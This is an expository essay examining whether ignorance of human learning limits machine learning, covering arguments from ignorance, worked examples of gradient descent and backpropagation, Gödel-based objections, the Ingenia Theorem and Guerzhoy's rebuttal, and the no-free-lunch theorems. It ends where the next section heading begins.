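# Does Not Knowing How Humans Learn Limit What Artificial Learning Systems Can Do?

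## The arguments at issue and the terms they use

An artificial learning system is a machine that gets its behaviour mainly from data or feedback, by adjusting internal numbers, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots, works this way. Researchers have compared such machines with human learners from the start. McCarthy et al. (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, planned a two-month study on the conjecture that every aspect of learning could, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Seventy years later, neuroscientists and psychologists know a good deal about parts of human learning but cannot yet fully describe how it works. Engineers have nonetheless built machines that learn.

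People draw opposite conclusions about whether not knowing how humans learn limits what artificial learning systems can do, and some go on to draw conclusions about the law. Their reasoning mostly takes one of three forms: a denying argument, a permitting argument and a policy argument.

### Three arguments from one gap in knowledge

People who make the denying argument conclude that machines will never match human learning. In standard form:

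1. Nobody knows how humans learn.
2. (Unstated) Nobody can build a machine that learns as well as a human without knowing how humans learn.
3. Therefore, nobody can build a machine that learns as well as a human.

This is an argument from ignorance, an inference from "we do not know that X" to a conclusion about whether X is so. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), a paper on the engineering of "strong AI", makes a related but milder argument. It concludes that engineers are still "behind the starting line" of building machines with human-like intelligence, because little is known about how brains work and the computers of the day have shortcomings. It does not claim that engineers will never build such machines.

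Speakers tend to leave premise 2 out because it sounds like common sense, but it needs a defence, since brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Premise 1 is about today, so the two premises together show at most that nobody can build such a machine today. To conclude that nobody ever could, the arguer must add that nobody will ever find out how humans learn.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, supply both missing pieces explicitly. Their target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general intelligence of a human being. They argue that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no amount of computation will reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can adequately model. They hold that nobody will ever have such a model of a human being in a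 natural and social environment. Because they give reasons why this ignorance must last, theirs is more than an argument from ignorance, whether or not the reasons amount to a proof. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds that the book in which they first made the case omits a further premise it needs, that there are no types of mathematical model besides the ones people know now. He sees no reason to accept this premise unless someone shows that any other type is logically impossible.

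The permitting argument starts from the same first premise and ends in a ban on pessimism:

1. Nobody knows how humans learn.
2. (Unstated) Only someone who knows how humans learn could have good grounds for asserting a limit on how well machines learn.
3. Therefore, nobody may assert such a limit.

Sceptics about AGI often point out that people learn and generalise from less data than computers do. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that it is far too early to claim with any confidence that human ability is unique, and that claims about the future are best left open. The physicist David Deutsch went further in nav.al's *deutsch files iii*, saying that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it.

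Premise 2 is false as stated. Some limits on learning hold for every learner, and mathematicians found them without studying the brain. The usual example is the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun interprets to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This applies to people too, so the theorems alone do not put machines below people. To show that a particular machine falls short of people, an experimenter has to know how well people perform, which is far easier to find out than how they do it. Deutsch's remark is also about proof, and a person can have good evidence for a limit without proving it. It is still reasonable to expect some support for a claimed limit, and ignorance of the brain does not provide it. Some speakers go on to conclude that there is no limit, but that is also an argument from ignorance and is no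 better than the denying argument.

The policy argument comes in two versions with opposite conclusions. Here is the restricting version:

1. Nobody knows how humans learn, so nobody can say how close machines are to matching them.
2. (Unstated) Where nobody can rule out a dangerous capability, governments should restrict the technology until somebody can.
3. Therefore, governments should restrict AI.

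And the version for leaving AI alone:

1. Nobody knows how humans learn, so nobody can say how to build a machine that matches them.
2. (Unstated) Governments should not restrict a technology over a danger until somebody can say how to build the dangerous thing.
3. Therefore, governments should leave AI alone.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to the second version in a 2023 interview with the *Financial Times*. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone has a design for a system that can rival even a cat at learning. He compared the push for regulation to regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes existed.

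The unstated premise of the policy argument is a rule about who has to prove what before a government acts, and no discovery about the brain could confirm or refute it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early risk adopting ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed. Each version of the policy argument considers only one of these risks.

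Both versions also make it easy to confuse not knowing how humans learn with not knowing how AI models work. The same document describes the inner workings of AI models as "poorly understood", which might justify rules even if neuroscientists fully understood human learning. Some dangers also don't depend on human-like learning. In one competition, according to the report, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that is useful to an attacker however the agent acquired it.

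### How present systems learn

Premise 2 of the denying argument is a claim about what builders must know, so their methods are relevant. Nearly all leading systems use deep learning, in which data pass through layers of simple processing units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection between units has a strength, called its "weight". Training consists of changing the weights when the output is wrong.

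An example with one weight illustrates the principle. Suppose a machine predicts the price of a phone call by multiplying its length in minutes by a weight *w*, which starts at 0.5. For a two-minute call, it predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1 penny. The bill shows 3 pence, so the error is 1 − 3 = −2. Squaring this gives 4, the squared error, which is a common measure of how wrong a prediction is.

Which way should *w* move, and how far? Calculus gives the slope of the squared error with respect to *w*: 2 × (prediction − true price) × minutes, which here is 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The negative sign means that raising *w* lowers the error. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*:

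new *w* = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

The machine now predicts 1.8 pence for the same call, and the squared error has dropped from 4 to 1.44. A second round raises *w* to 1.14 and the prediction to 2.28 pence. After ten rounds, the prediction is within about a hundredth of a penny of the bill, and *w* is close to 1.5, the true price per minute.

The program learned the tariff, 1.5, from the data by following the programmer's rule for reducing error. The programmer did, however, decide that price should be proportional to length. If the phone company had also charged a connection fee, no value of *w* would have fitted every call. A learner's inductive bias is a built-in preference of this sort, which makes it generalise in one way rather than another.

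Large networks have billions of weights, most of them many layers away from the output. Working out how much each one contributed to an error is the problem of credit assignment. Backpropagation solves it by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus. If a second weight *v* = 2 follows the first, *w*, the starting prediction becomes 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 pence and the miss is −1. The slope for *v* is 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2, because the number arriving at *v* is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The slope for *w* is 2 × (−1) × 2 × 2 = −8, because *v* doubles the effect of *w* on the output. The correction to *w* is therefore four times as large as the correction to *v*. In a real network the program does the same calculation for every weight in one backward sweep.

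Pretraining applies this procedure to enormous quantities of text. The program shows the network a passage, has it predict the next word, and checks the prediction against the word the writer used, so the correct answers are already in the text. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that this suits language because the number of possible words is finite, so the network can give each one a probability even though nobody can predict exactly which word will follow. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. Developers then usually fine-tune the pretrained network on a smaller body of data closer to its intended use.

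In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the success or failure of its actions instead of from a stock of right answers. The score for an action often arrives late. In chess, the only score that matters comes at the end of the game, and LeCun describes the method as a way of attributing credit to individual moves "going backward". Formally, the system adjusts itself to increase the expected sum of its scores, called rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth about 0.73 now. For a chatbot, the score may come from people who rate its answers. If the output is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, so no human judge is necessary.

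None of these procedures contains a theory of how people learn. Builders need a measure of error or success and a rule for improving on it. This makes premise 2 look doubtful, but it doesn't show that the procedures will reach human performance. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, think that the ability "to learn as humans do" is still out of reach. One of their reasons is that a system's mode of operation is fixed once its developers release it, whereas a child goes on learning. They say human experts do much of what should count as learning by choosing the data, designing the rewards and deciding when to train again.

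### What "as well as humans" and "cannot" might mean

Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms, especially "human-level" and "human-like". *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines human-like intelligence as thinking by processes comparable to ours, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as we do, by whatever process. Neither implies the other. A cheap chess computer beats nearly everyone without playing the way people play, and a faithful model of how a child learns could still learn poorly. Some writers use "human-like" merely for behaviour that resembles ours. Rapaport draws a similar distinction between simulating a person, which requires only the same results, and emulating one, which requires getting them in the same way.

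Premise 2 of the denying argument is close to true on the human-like reading, because engineers can hardly set out to copy a mechanism that nobody has described, though they might find it by accident. The premise is much less plausible on the human-level reading, which is the one most people care about when they ask about jobs or dangers. The denying argument often seems plausible because of the first reading and important because of the second.

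The term "human-level" also requires a human standard for comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and excludes physical skills and the combined expertise of all people. If that combined expertise were the standard, a machine might fail a test that every living person would also fail.

"Cannot" is also ambiguous. A feasibility claim, a claim that people can or cannot build a given kind of system, may be about what is possible in principle or about what is possible in practice, with the time, money and knowledge people have. Deutsch made both kinds of claim, without contradiction, in an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012). He argued that AGI must be possible because the known laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including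 a brain. He also thought that the field had made no progress in six decades and would make none until it had better philosophy.

Landgrebe and Smith dispute Deutsch's physical principle, but they also argue that even if it holds, simulating a brain would require its equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. This is a practical objection, although they call AGI mathematically impossible. Rapaport's main complaint about their book was that they had shown at most a practical impossibility with current techniques. Intractable problems fall between mathematical and practical impossibility because they are solvable in principle but need resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem. For example, a salesman who compares every round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to consider, while 20 cities give him about 6 × 10^16.

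The claim that machines will eventually match human intelligence is different from the claim that they will do so soon, and the two need different evidence. LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He also thinks the field needs several conceptual breakthroughs first, and he is scornful of small, secretive teams that promise AGI within a few years. The Dartmouth proposers made a claim about what is possible in principle and, in the same short text, hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work. Slow progress that summer would be evidence against the hope but not against the claim about what is possible. A claim about "soon" also needs a date to be useful, since a five-year forecast and a fifty-year forecast call for different laws.

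An assessment of one of these arguments starts with the exact limit it asserts and any proof offered for it. A sound proof would settle the matter whatever anybody knew about brains, but nobody can check a proof of a vague claim. If no proof holds up, the next step is to establish what researchers do not know about human learning, because "nobody knows how humans learn" may overstate the gap. It is then possible to decide whether the gap counts as evidence about machines at all. The record of earlier predictions comes next, followed by measurements of how much data and computation people and machines need and of whether machines can keep learning after training. This evidence bears directly on the claimed limit, even if the argument from ignorance has failed. Rules on AI come last because they depend on all of these answers and on a judgement about which mistakes would be worse.

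## Stating the claimed limit exactly and checking any proof of it

The claim that machines will never learn as well as humans may mean several things, and proving one would not settle the others. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts these meanings in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) using the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can work out and how much time and memory they need. The paper is about language models, the networks behind chatbots, but most of its classification also applies to other artificial learning systems.

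### Five kinds of limit

A sceptic may hold that human-level use of language is

1. not computable, so that no program could produce it however long it ran;
2. computable but intractable, so that every program for it would take impractically long;
3. not learnable, so that a fast enough program exists but a language model cannot arrive at it from a feasible amount of data;
4. not representable, so that no setting of a language model's weights would produce it;
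5. not a computation at all, so that it makes no sense to look for a program.

Each claim needs different support. Guerzhoy also separates "cannot", which needs a proof, from "may be unable to", which is a conjecture or an intuition. Some writers don't make clear which claim they are making. He finds that one passage about moral thinking in Noam Chomsky's 2023 essay on ChatGPT could be read as any of the five claims.

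The term "human-level" also needs a mathematical definition before anyone can prove a theorem that uses it. Guerzhoy suggests that a system would reach this level if people, including experts who check its facts and reasoning, could not tell its language from a human's in any setting. That test would be demanding, but it is not a mathematical definition.

### Gödel's theorem and the claim that thinking is not computation

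To show that a human ability is not computable, a sceptic has to define the ability precisely, prove that no program has it, and show that people have it. Mathematicians can sometimes do the first two. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But no person can tell that for every program either, so his result does not identify an ability that people have and programs lack.

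The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose thought that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 separates humans from machines. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any formal system F that can express elementary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, because a proof would lead to a contradiction, and so G is true. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) sets out their argument that humans can find G for any such system and see that it is true, while a machine bound by F cannot. If so, human mathematicians are not machines of this kind.

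The weak point in this argument is the condition "if F is consistent". F can itself prove that if F is consistent, then G holds, so the human can prove more than the machine only by knowing that F is consistent. A system that could prove everything a mathematician would accept as proved would be enormous, and it is hard to see how the mathematician could know that it contained no contradiction. Mathematicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic.

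*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) avoids Gödel's theorem and works directly with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It concludes, more cautiously, that at least some human being cannot be both computable and sound, in a specific sense of "sound". Anyone who thinks that people are computable can accept this and give up soundness, since people make mistakes. Turing had already made much the same point about machines in a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), where he observed that the argument from Gödel's theorem assumes a machine that makes no errors, and that intelligence does not require this. Today's learning systems do not fit the assumption, since they produce plausible falsehoods along with truths.

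Guerzhoy classes the direct form of the Gödel argument as a claim that human thought is not computable. He notes that it often leads to the fifth kind of claim, because Penrose allows that thinking may be a computation in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. That is a hypothesis about physics, and to establish it someone would have to find a process in the brain that no ordinary computer can simulate and show that thinking depends on it.

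Landgrebe and Smith's argument also belongs under the fifth heading, although Guerzhoy does not discuss it. They divide the world into "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, and "complex systems", whose behaviour people cannot. The formal core of their argument is that complex systems are not ergodic, which means roughly that averages over such a system's past behaviour do not reliably predict what it will do next. They class computers as logic systems, and the human mind and body together as a complex system. They conclude in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) that a machine can at best partially emulate a human, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

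The comparison does little to help Landgrebe and Smith's case, because weather forecasts are useful and have become more accurate even though nobody has completely solved the weather. Rapaport makes the same point about self-driving cars, for which Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. He also cites his colleague Stuart Shapiro's remark that human-level intelligence covers a range, and a machine only needs to fall within it. Finally, he points out that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody can understand them.

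Landgrebe and Smith have a reply to the engineer who says that nobody needs to write down the equations because the machine will learn from data. According to Rapaport, they hold that no distribution exists that could supply adequate training data for language, because people keep changing how they use it as they speak. This claim is about learnability rather than whether thinking is computation. People also have to learn language from a limited and shifting sample, so to establish the claim, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a partial emulation always falls short of human performance, however much data went into it.

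### Claims about cost, capacity and learning

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's best-known argument against computational theories of the mind rests on the amount of computation required. Someone who moves a cup does not check whether the walls have changed colour, but almost any belief might turn out to matter to almost any other. The "frame problem" is working out what a change affects and what it doesn't, and in full generality it is intractable. Guerzhoy treats Fodor's argument as a "may be" claim because Fodor does not say that people always solve the problem exactly. To turn it into a "cannot" claim, a sceptic would have to show that even the rough version, which people solve within seconds and with a brain of limited size, is intractable. Anyone who showed this would then have to explain how brains solve it.

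Claims about what a system can represent are easier to prove, provided the system is simple. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous *n* − 1 words, using counts of how often each sequence occurred in a text corpus. For a fixed *n*, no such model can add two arbitrary whole numbers, because with long enough numbers some of the digits it needs fall outside its window. This proof is valid for n-gram models, just as the proofs in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) are valid for single-layer networks. Critics who liken language models to n-gram models, most famously in the phrase "stochastic parrots", need a further proof that the larger system has the same defect. Guerzhoy doubts they can supply it. "Universal approximation" theorems suggest that sufficiently large neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms.

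These theorems do not show that training will find the right weights, so the question becomes what a network can learn rather than what it can represent. LeCun's case against language models is also about learning. He holds that human-level language needs a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict what will happen, and that language models have none. Since a large enough network could in principle contain a world model, Guerzhoy takes the implicit claim to be that a network cannot learn one from text alone. He gives the same reading to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that language models cannot reason about interventions.

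Guerzhoy concludes that surprisingly many sceptical arguments, including some that sound much stronger, reduce to claims about learnability, which affects how they should be tested. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that any model trained purely on text would be unable to complete the prompt "Three plus five equals", which the language model GPT-2 had failed to complete. Its larger successor, GPT-3, could complete it. Guerzhoy suggests that either GPT-2 was too small or a network can learn something like a world model from text after all. An experiment could refute Bender and Koller's prediction because it named a task and a type of system. A proof that something is unlearnable would also have to establish how much data or computation every learner of that type needs for the task.

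### The Ingenia Theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer the most developed proof of this sort. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation. They also allow that it may be an efficient one. Their target is the belief that engineers can produce it by machine learning, and they say that they "formally prove" the task to be intractable.

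They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a human. She can draw examples from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation *s* with something a human might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the length of a situation in bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of those that a human might show in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia also has a limit *K* on the length of her program, which stands for the computer memory she can afford. The problem, which the paper names AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, such that

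Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess, which is 25% if people might do one of 4 things. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. With ε(*n*) = 1/*n* and situations of 300 bits, a success rate of about 25.3% would be enough. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that obeys the same rule.

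The paper also makes her task easier in other ways. Her data contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, whereas real developers take much of theirs from the internet. She may use any existing or future learning method. A program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

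Their proof makes use of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. Someone supplies examples that pair a string of *n* bits with a yes-or-no answer, a maximum program length *k*, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of length at most *k* gives the right answer every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case the success rate is at most

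1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*))

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For *n* = 300 and *c* = 1/2, the excess over one half is about 0.000006. The task is to say which case holds. It may sound easy, since the two cases are so far apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. That means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class NP, whose members are problems with solutions that a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

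Van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning fast could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast:

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning fast.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as "situations" and its yes-or-no answers as "behaviours", and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run M on examples from this instance, so that it returns a program.
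4. Try the program on fresh examples and count the correct answers.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
6. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it does not, answer that none does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, M will eventually find one that beats a coin toss by the required margin. With *n* = 300 and a margin of 1/*n*, that program would be right about 50.3% of the time. If no perfect program exists, no program of the permitted length is right more than 50.0006% of the time. About a million fresh examples would reliably tell these two success rates apart. The whole procedure is therefore fast and nearly always correct, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

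The contradiction depends on two unproved assumptions. The first is that P ≠ NP, meaning that a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP, NP-hardness is no obstacle. The second is that randomness does not make NP problems easy, which the proof needs because the procedure uses random sampling. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, so the lack of proof is a weak ground for rejecting the theorem.

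Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They do not think that building the mind piece by piece would help, since an efficient way to build the parts and join them would be an efficient way to build the whole. They also say that people who find existing systems human-like have not tested them critically enough. This inference is reasonable if the theorem is sound and covers human behaviour. Otherwise, it protects the theory from evidence, because any test that a machine passed would count as a bad test.

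The paper's claim about existing systems is a reason for suspicion. Van Rooij and colleagues state that these systems fail to do even slightly better than chance, which is the paper's own low standard. Yet a language model that picks the writer's actual next word once in ten attempts, from a vocabulary of 50,000, does 5,000 times better than chance. They could answer that predicting words is only a small part of human behaviour, but neither the formula nor the proof contains that distinction.

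### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the second step of the procedure. The proof supposes a method M that learns human behaviour, but then applies M to examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. M could work well on human behaviour and fail on these examples, in which case there would be no contradiction. The criticised paper uses D for human behaviour when it introduces the problem and for an arbitrary distribution when it proves the theorem.

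Van Rooij and colleagues could define AI-by-Learning so that M must cope with every such distribution, as the appendix to their paper does. Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work under that definition. But the theorem then means that no fast method learns everything that is efficiently computable. Researchers have broadly accepted this since the 1980s, and people cannot learn everything of this kind either.

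The proof uses no facts about people, so Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images that researchers use to train and test vision systems. The same proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, but machines have done so since 2012. In case anyone suspects that engineers somehow solved an intractable problem, he also offers the easier task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below a threshold. The proof would imply that this task is intractable too, although it is certainly tractable.

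A numerical example shows what went wrong. If each situation is described by 300 bits, there are 2^300 possible situations, or about 2 × 10^90. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could store a lookup table with the right behaviour for each. But suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever one particular bit is 1, and the learner has to find out which bit. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 20 examples, the chance that any of the 299 wrong bits still fits the data is below 0.03%. If none does, the learner can answer correctly in all 2 × 10^90 situations, having seen at most 20 of them.

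The learner in this example succeeds partly because it has only 300 rules to choose from, but a learner can also succeed when the number of possible rules is vast. Suppose the answer is "yes" when an odd number of 1s appear in some unknown selection of the 300 positions. There are 2^300 possible selections, as many as there are situations. Each example gives one equation with 300 unknowns, so about 320 random examples and the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations will almost certainly identify the right selection. But if the answers came from a good cryptographic function, millions of examples would not help. The situations are the same length in all three cases, so whether a learner succeeds depends on the structure of the rule and whether the learner can exploit it.

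Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English mostly produce grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy argues that the proof would have to show that this structure does not make human behaviour learnable, which would require a mathematical description of that behaviour. He does not claim that the structure does make it learnable. The ignorance that sceptics cite in the denying argument also prevents this proof, because nobody can prove a theorem about a distribution they cannot describe.

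A problem that is hard in general can have easy instances. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. It is intractable in general, if P and NP differ, but fast methods exist for formulas in which every clause has only two terms. Theorem proving is another example. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that finding proofs in a standard theory of the real numbers is exponentially hard in general, although a method exists in principle. Mathematicians still prove theorems about real numbers, and AI systems now do so too. Computational Complexity's blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) even says that AI and other advances have brought most of the good things people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbreakable. That is roughly what one would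 expect if most problems people care about have structure that a learner can use, since cryptographers design codes to have none.

The objection also undermines the claim that real engineers face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution. They did not prove that human behaviour is at least as hard to learn as the worst of these distributions, so their result does not set a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

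Guerzhoy considers one promising way to repair the proof. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms have outputs that no learner can predict, so perhaps parts of human behaviour are unlearnable. For example, a person with a pencil and a secret random key could encrypt messages by hand, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. But other people would fail too, so nobody would call a machine less than human for failing. Most people can execute only short algorithms in their heads. When they use paper, the intermediate steps may appear in the data and make learning easier, and many of the algorithms they follow exist as published computer code that a machine could learn from. To repair the proof this way, a sceptic would have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both provably unlearnable and interesting in its own right.

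The theorem concerns human-like behaviour, not human-level performance, a further limitation that Guerzhoy does not discuss at length. Under its formula, a program succeeds when it does what humans might do, so a superhuman chess program's moves would count as failures whenever no human would make them. Van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)" throughout, as if one result covered both. Even a sound proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would leave open whether they can match people's performance by other means, such as learning from a computer that checks their answers.

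Van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion for psychologists in a June 2026 journal article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. Some psychologists had begun to use AI systems in place of human participants. They write that training AI systems to human-level cognition has been shown to be intractable, and that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI in this way. In the preprint, they say that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The published version changes this to "cannot realistically" and limits the claim to "domain-general" performance, meaning performance across many different kinds of task. In a footnote to the preprint, they concede that AI systems may predict or mimic people on clearly bounded tasks. Van Rooij was less guarded in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, an announcement by her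 university, Radboud, where she said that AI systems can "never" be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition.

The remark about the sun does not follow even if one ignores Guerzhoy's objection. The theorem describes how the computation needed for a general solution grows as situations get longer, but not how much is needed for any particular length. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues more generally that results in complexity theory have no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human capabilities because they are mainly about limiting behaviour. That is too sweeping, since cryptographers use such results, together with estimates for keys of a definite length, to choose key lengths. But van Rooij and Guest offer no comparable estimate for human behaviour, and without one we cannot tell from the theorem whether the work would take ten years or ten billion.

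The second part of the restated argument is that nobody can automate cognitive science. It draws on work by Patricia Rich with de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, who modelled the task of inferring a system's cognitive processes from its observed behaviour and analysed how hard it is. If that task is intractable, perhaps nobody will ever learn how humans learn, which is the premise about the future that the denying argument needs. But an intractability result applies to human scientists as much as to machines, and scientists have still worked out a good deal about vision, memory and reward. They study particular systems rather than arbitrary ones, and they can examine the brain as well as behaviour.

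Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have answered Guerzhoy directly. The 2026 article treats the theorem as established and does not address his objection, although the journal that published the theorem has since published his reply. Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be too hard for any machine to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

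### The No Free Lunch theorems

The "no free lunch" theorems are sometimes offered as a simpler proof that machine learning has a limit. For example, two bits can describe four situations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and there are sixteen possible rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to each. A learner that has seen the right answers for three situations can discard fourteen of these rules. The remaining two give different answers for the fourth situation, so any answer is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all sixteen rules, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, whether it looks for patterns, ignores them or tosses a coin.

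The same calculation works for 300 bits, and it shows that data alone never determine how a learner should generalise. A learner needs some inductive bias, and a bias that helps with some rules must hurt with others. This limit applies to people too, so it does not put machines at a disadvantage.

The theorems also do not show that machines must do badly in the world as it is. The average counts every possible rule equally, and nearly all of those rules have no pattern. For 300-bit situations there are 2^(2^300) rules, and programs a million bits long can express at most 2^1,000,000 of them, a tiny fraction. The tasks people care about come overwhelmingly from that fraction. As Guerzhoy puts it, no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, but for any particular computable function a good model exists. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors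 to every part of a picture, learn well from photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists one no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples and another for optimisation, alongside results on "free lunches" in continuous spaces and in coevolution, so even the mathematical limit depends on which problems one includes.

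The Ingenia Theorem is a stronger result than this. It covers only cases in which a short, efficient program gives the right answers, so it does not rely on patternless rules. In its yes-or-no version, the learner does not lack data either. There are fewer than 2^(*k*+1) programs of at most *k* bits, so a number of examples roughly proportional to *k* would be enough to eliminate nearly all the bad ones if a computer could try every program, but that takes too long. A suitable inductive bias helps here too, because it directs the learner's search. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find a good enough bias for human behaviour, but he knows of no proof that finding one is mathematically impossible.

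### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy also argues against sceptics who believe that the mind is entirely physical. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. Suppose that, if P and NP differ, producing such organisms is intractable for any physical process. Then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The second option is defensible, because anyone able to wonder about it would have to live where it happened. But a sceptic who takes it must accept that unlikely event to keep the claim of intractability. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more sensible to doubt that P and NP differ, as a minority of computer scientists already do. A sceptic who assumes that they differ may therefore be begging the question.

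The obvious way out is to give up the claim that producing language users is intractable. The argument therefore counts against van Rooij and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". It has less force against their formal problem, in which Dr. Ingenia has to match human behaviour by learning from examples of it. Evolution had no such examples and no behaviour to match; it only had to produce some creature that could talk.

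The argument also does little to establish whether human-level AI is affordable. Evolution took billions of years and used an entire planet, and a process can be tractable in the mathematical sense and still cost far more than any company could pay. "Intractable" describes how the required computation grows as the task gets harder, and we can't infer that from one success on one planet. A sceptic can therefore accept everything Guerzhoy says about evolution and still hold that language models will not reach human level from all the text developers can collect. That is a claim about what one kind of system can learn, so testing it requires measuring what language models learn and how much data they use.

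## Finding out what is and is not known about human learning

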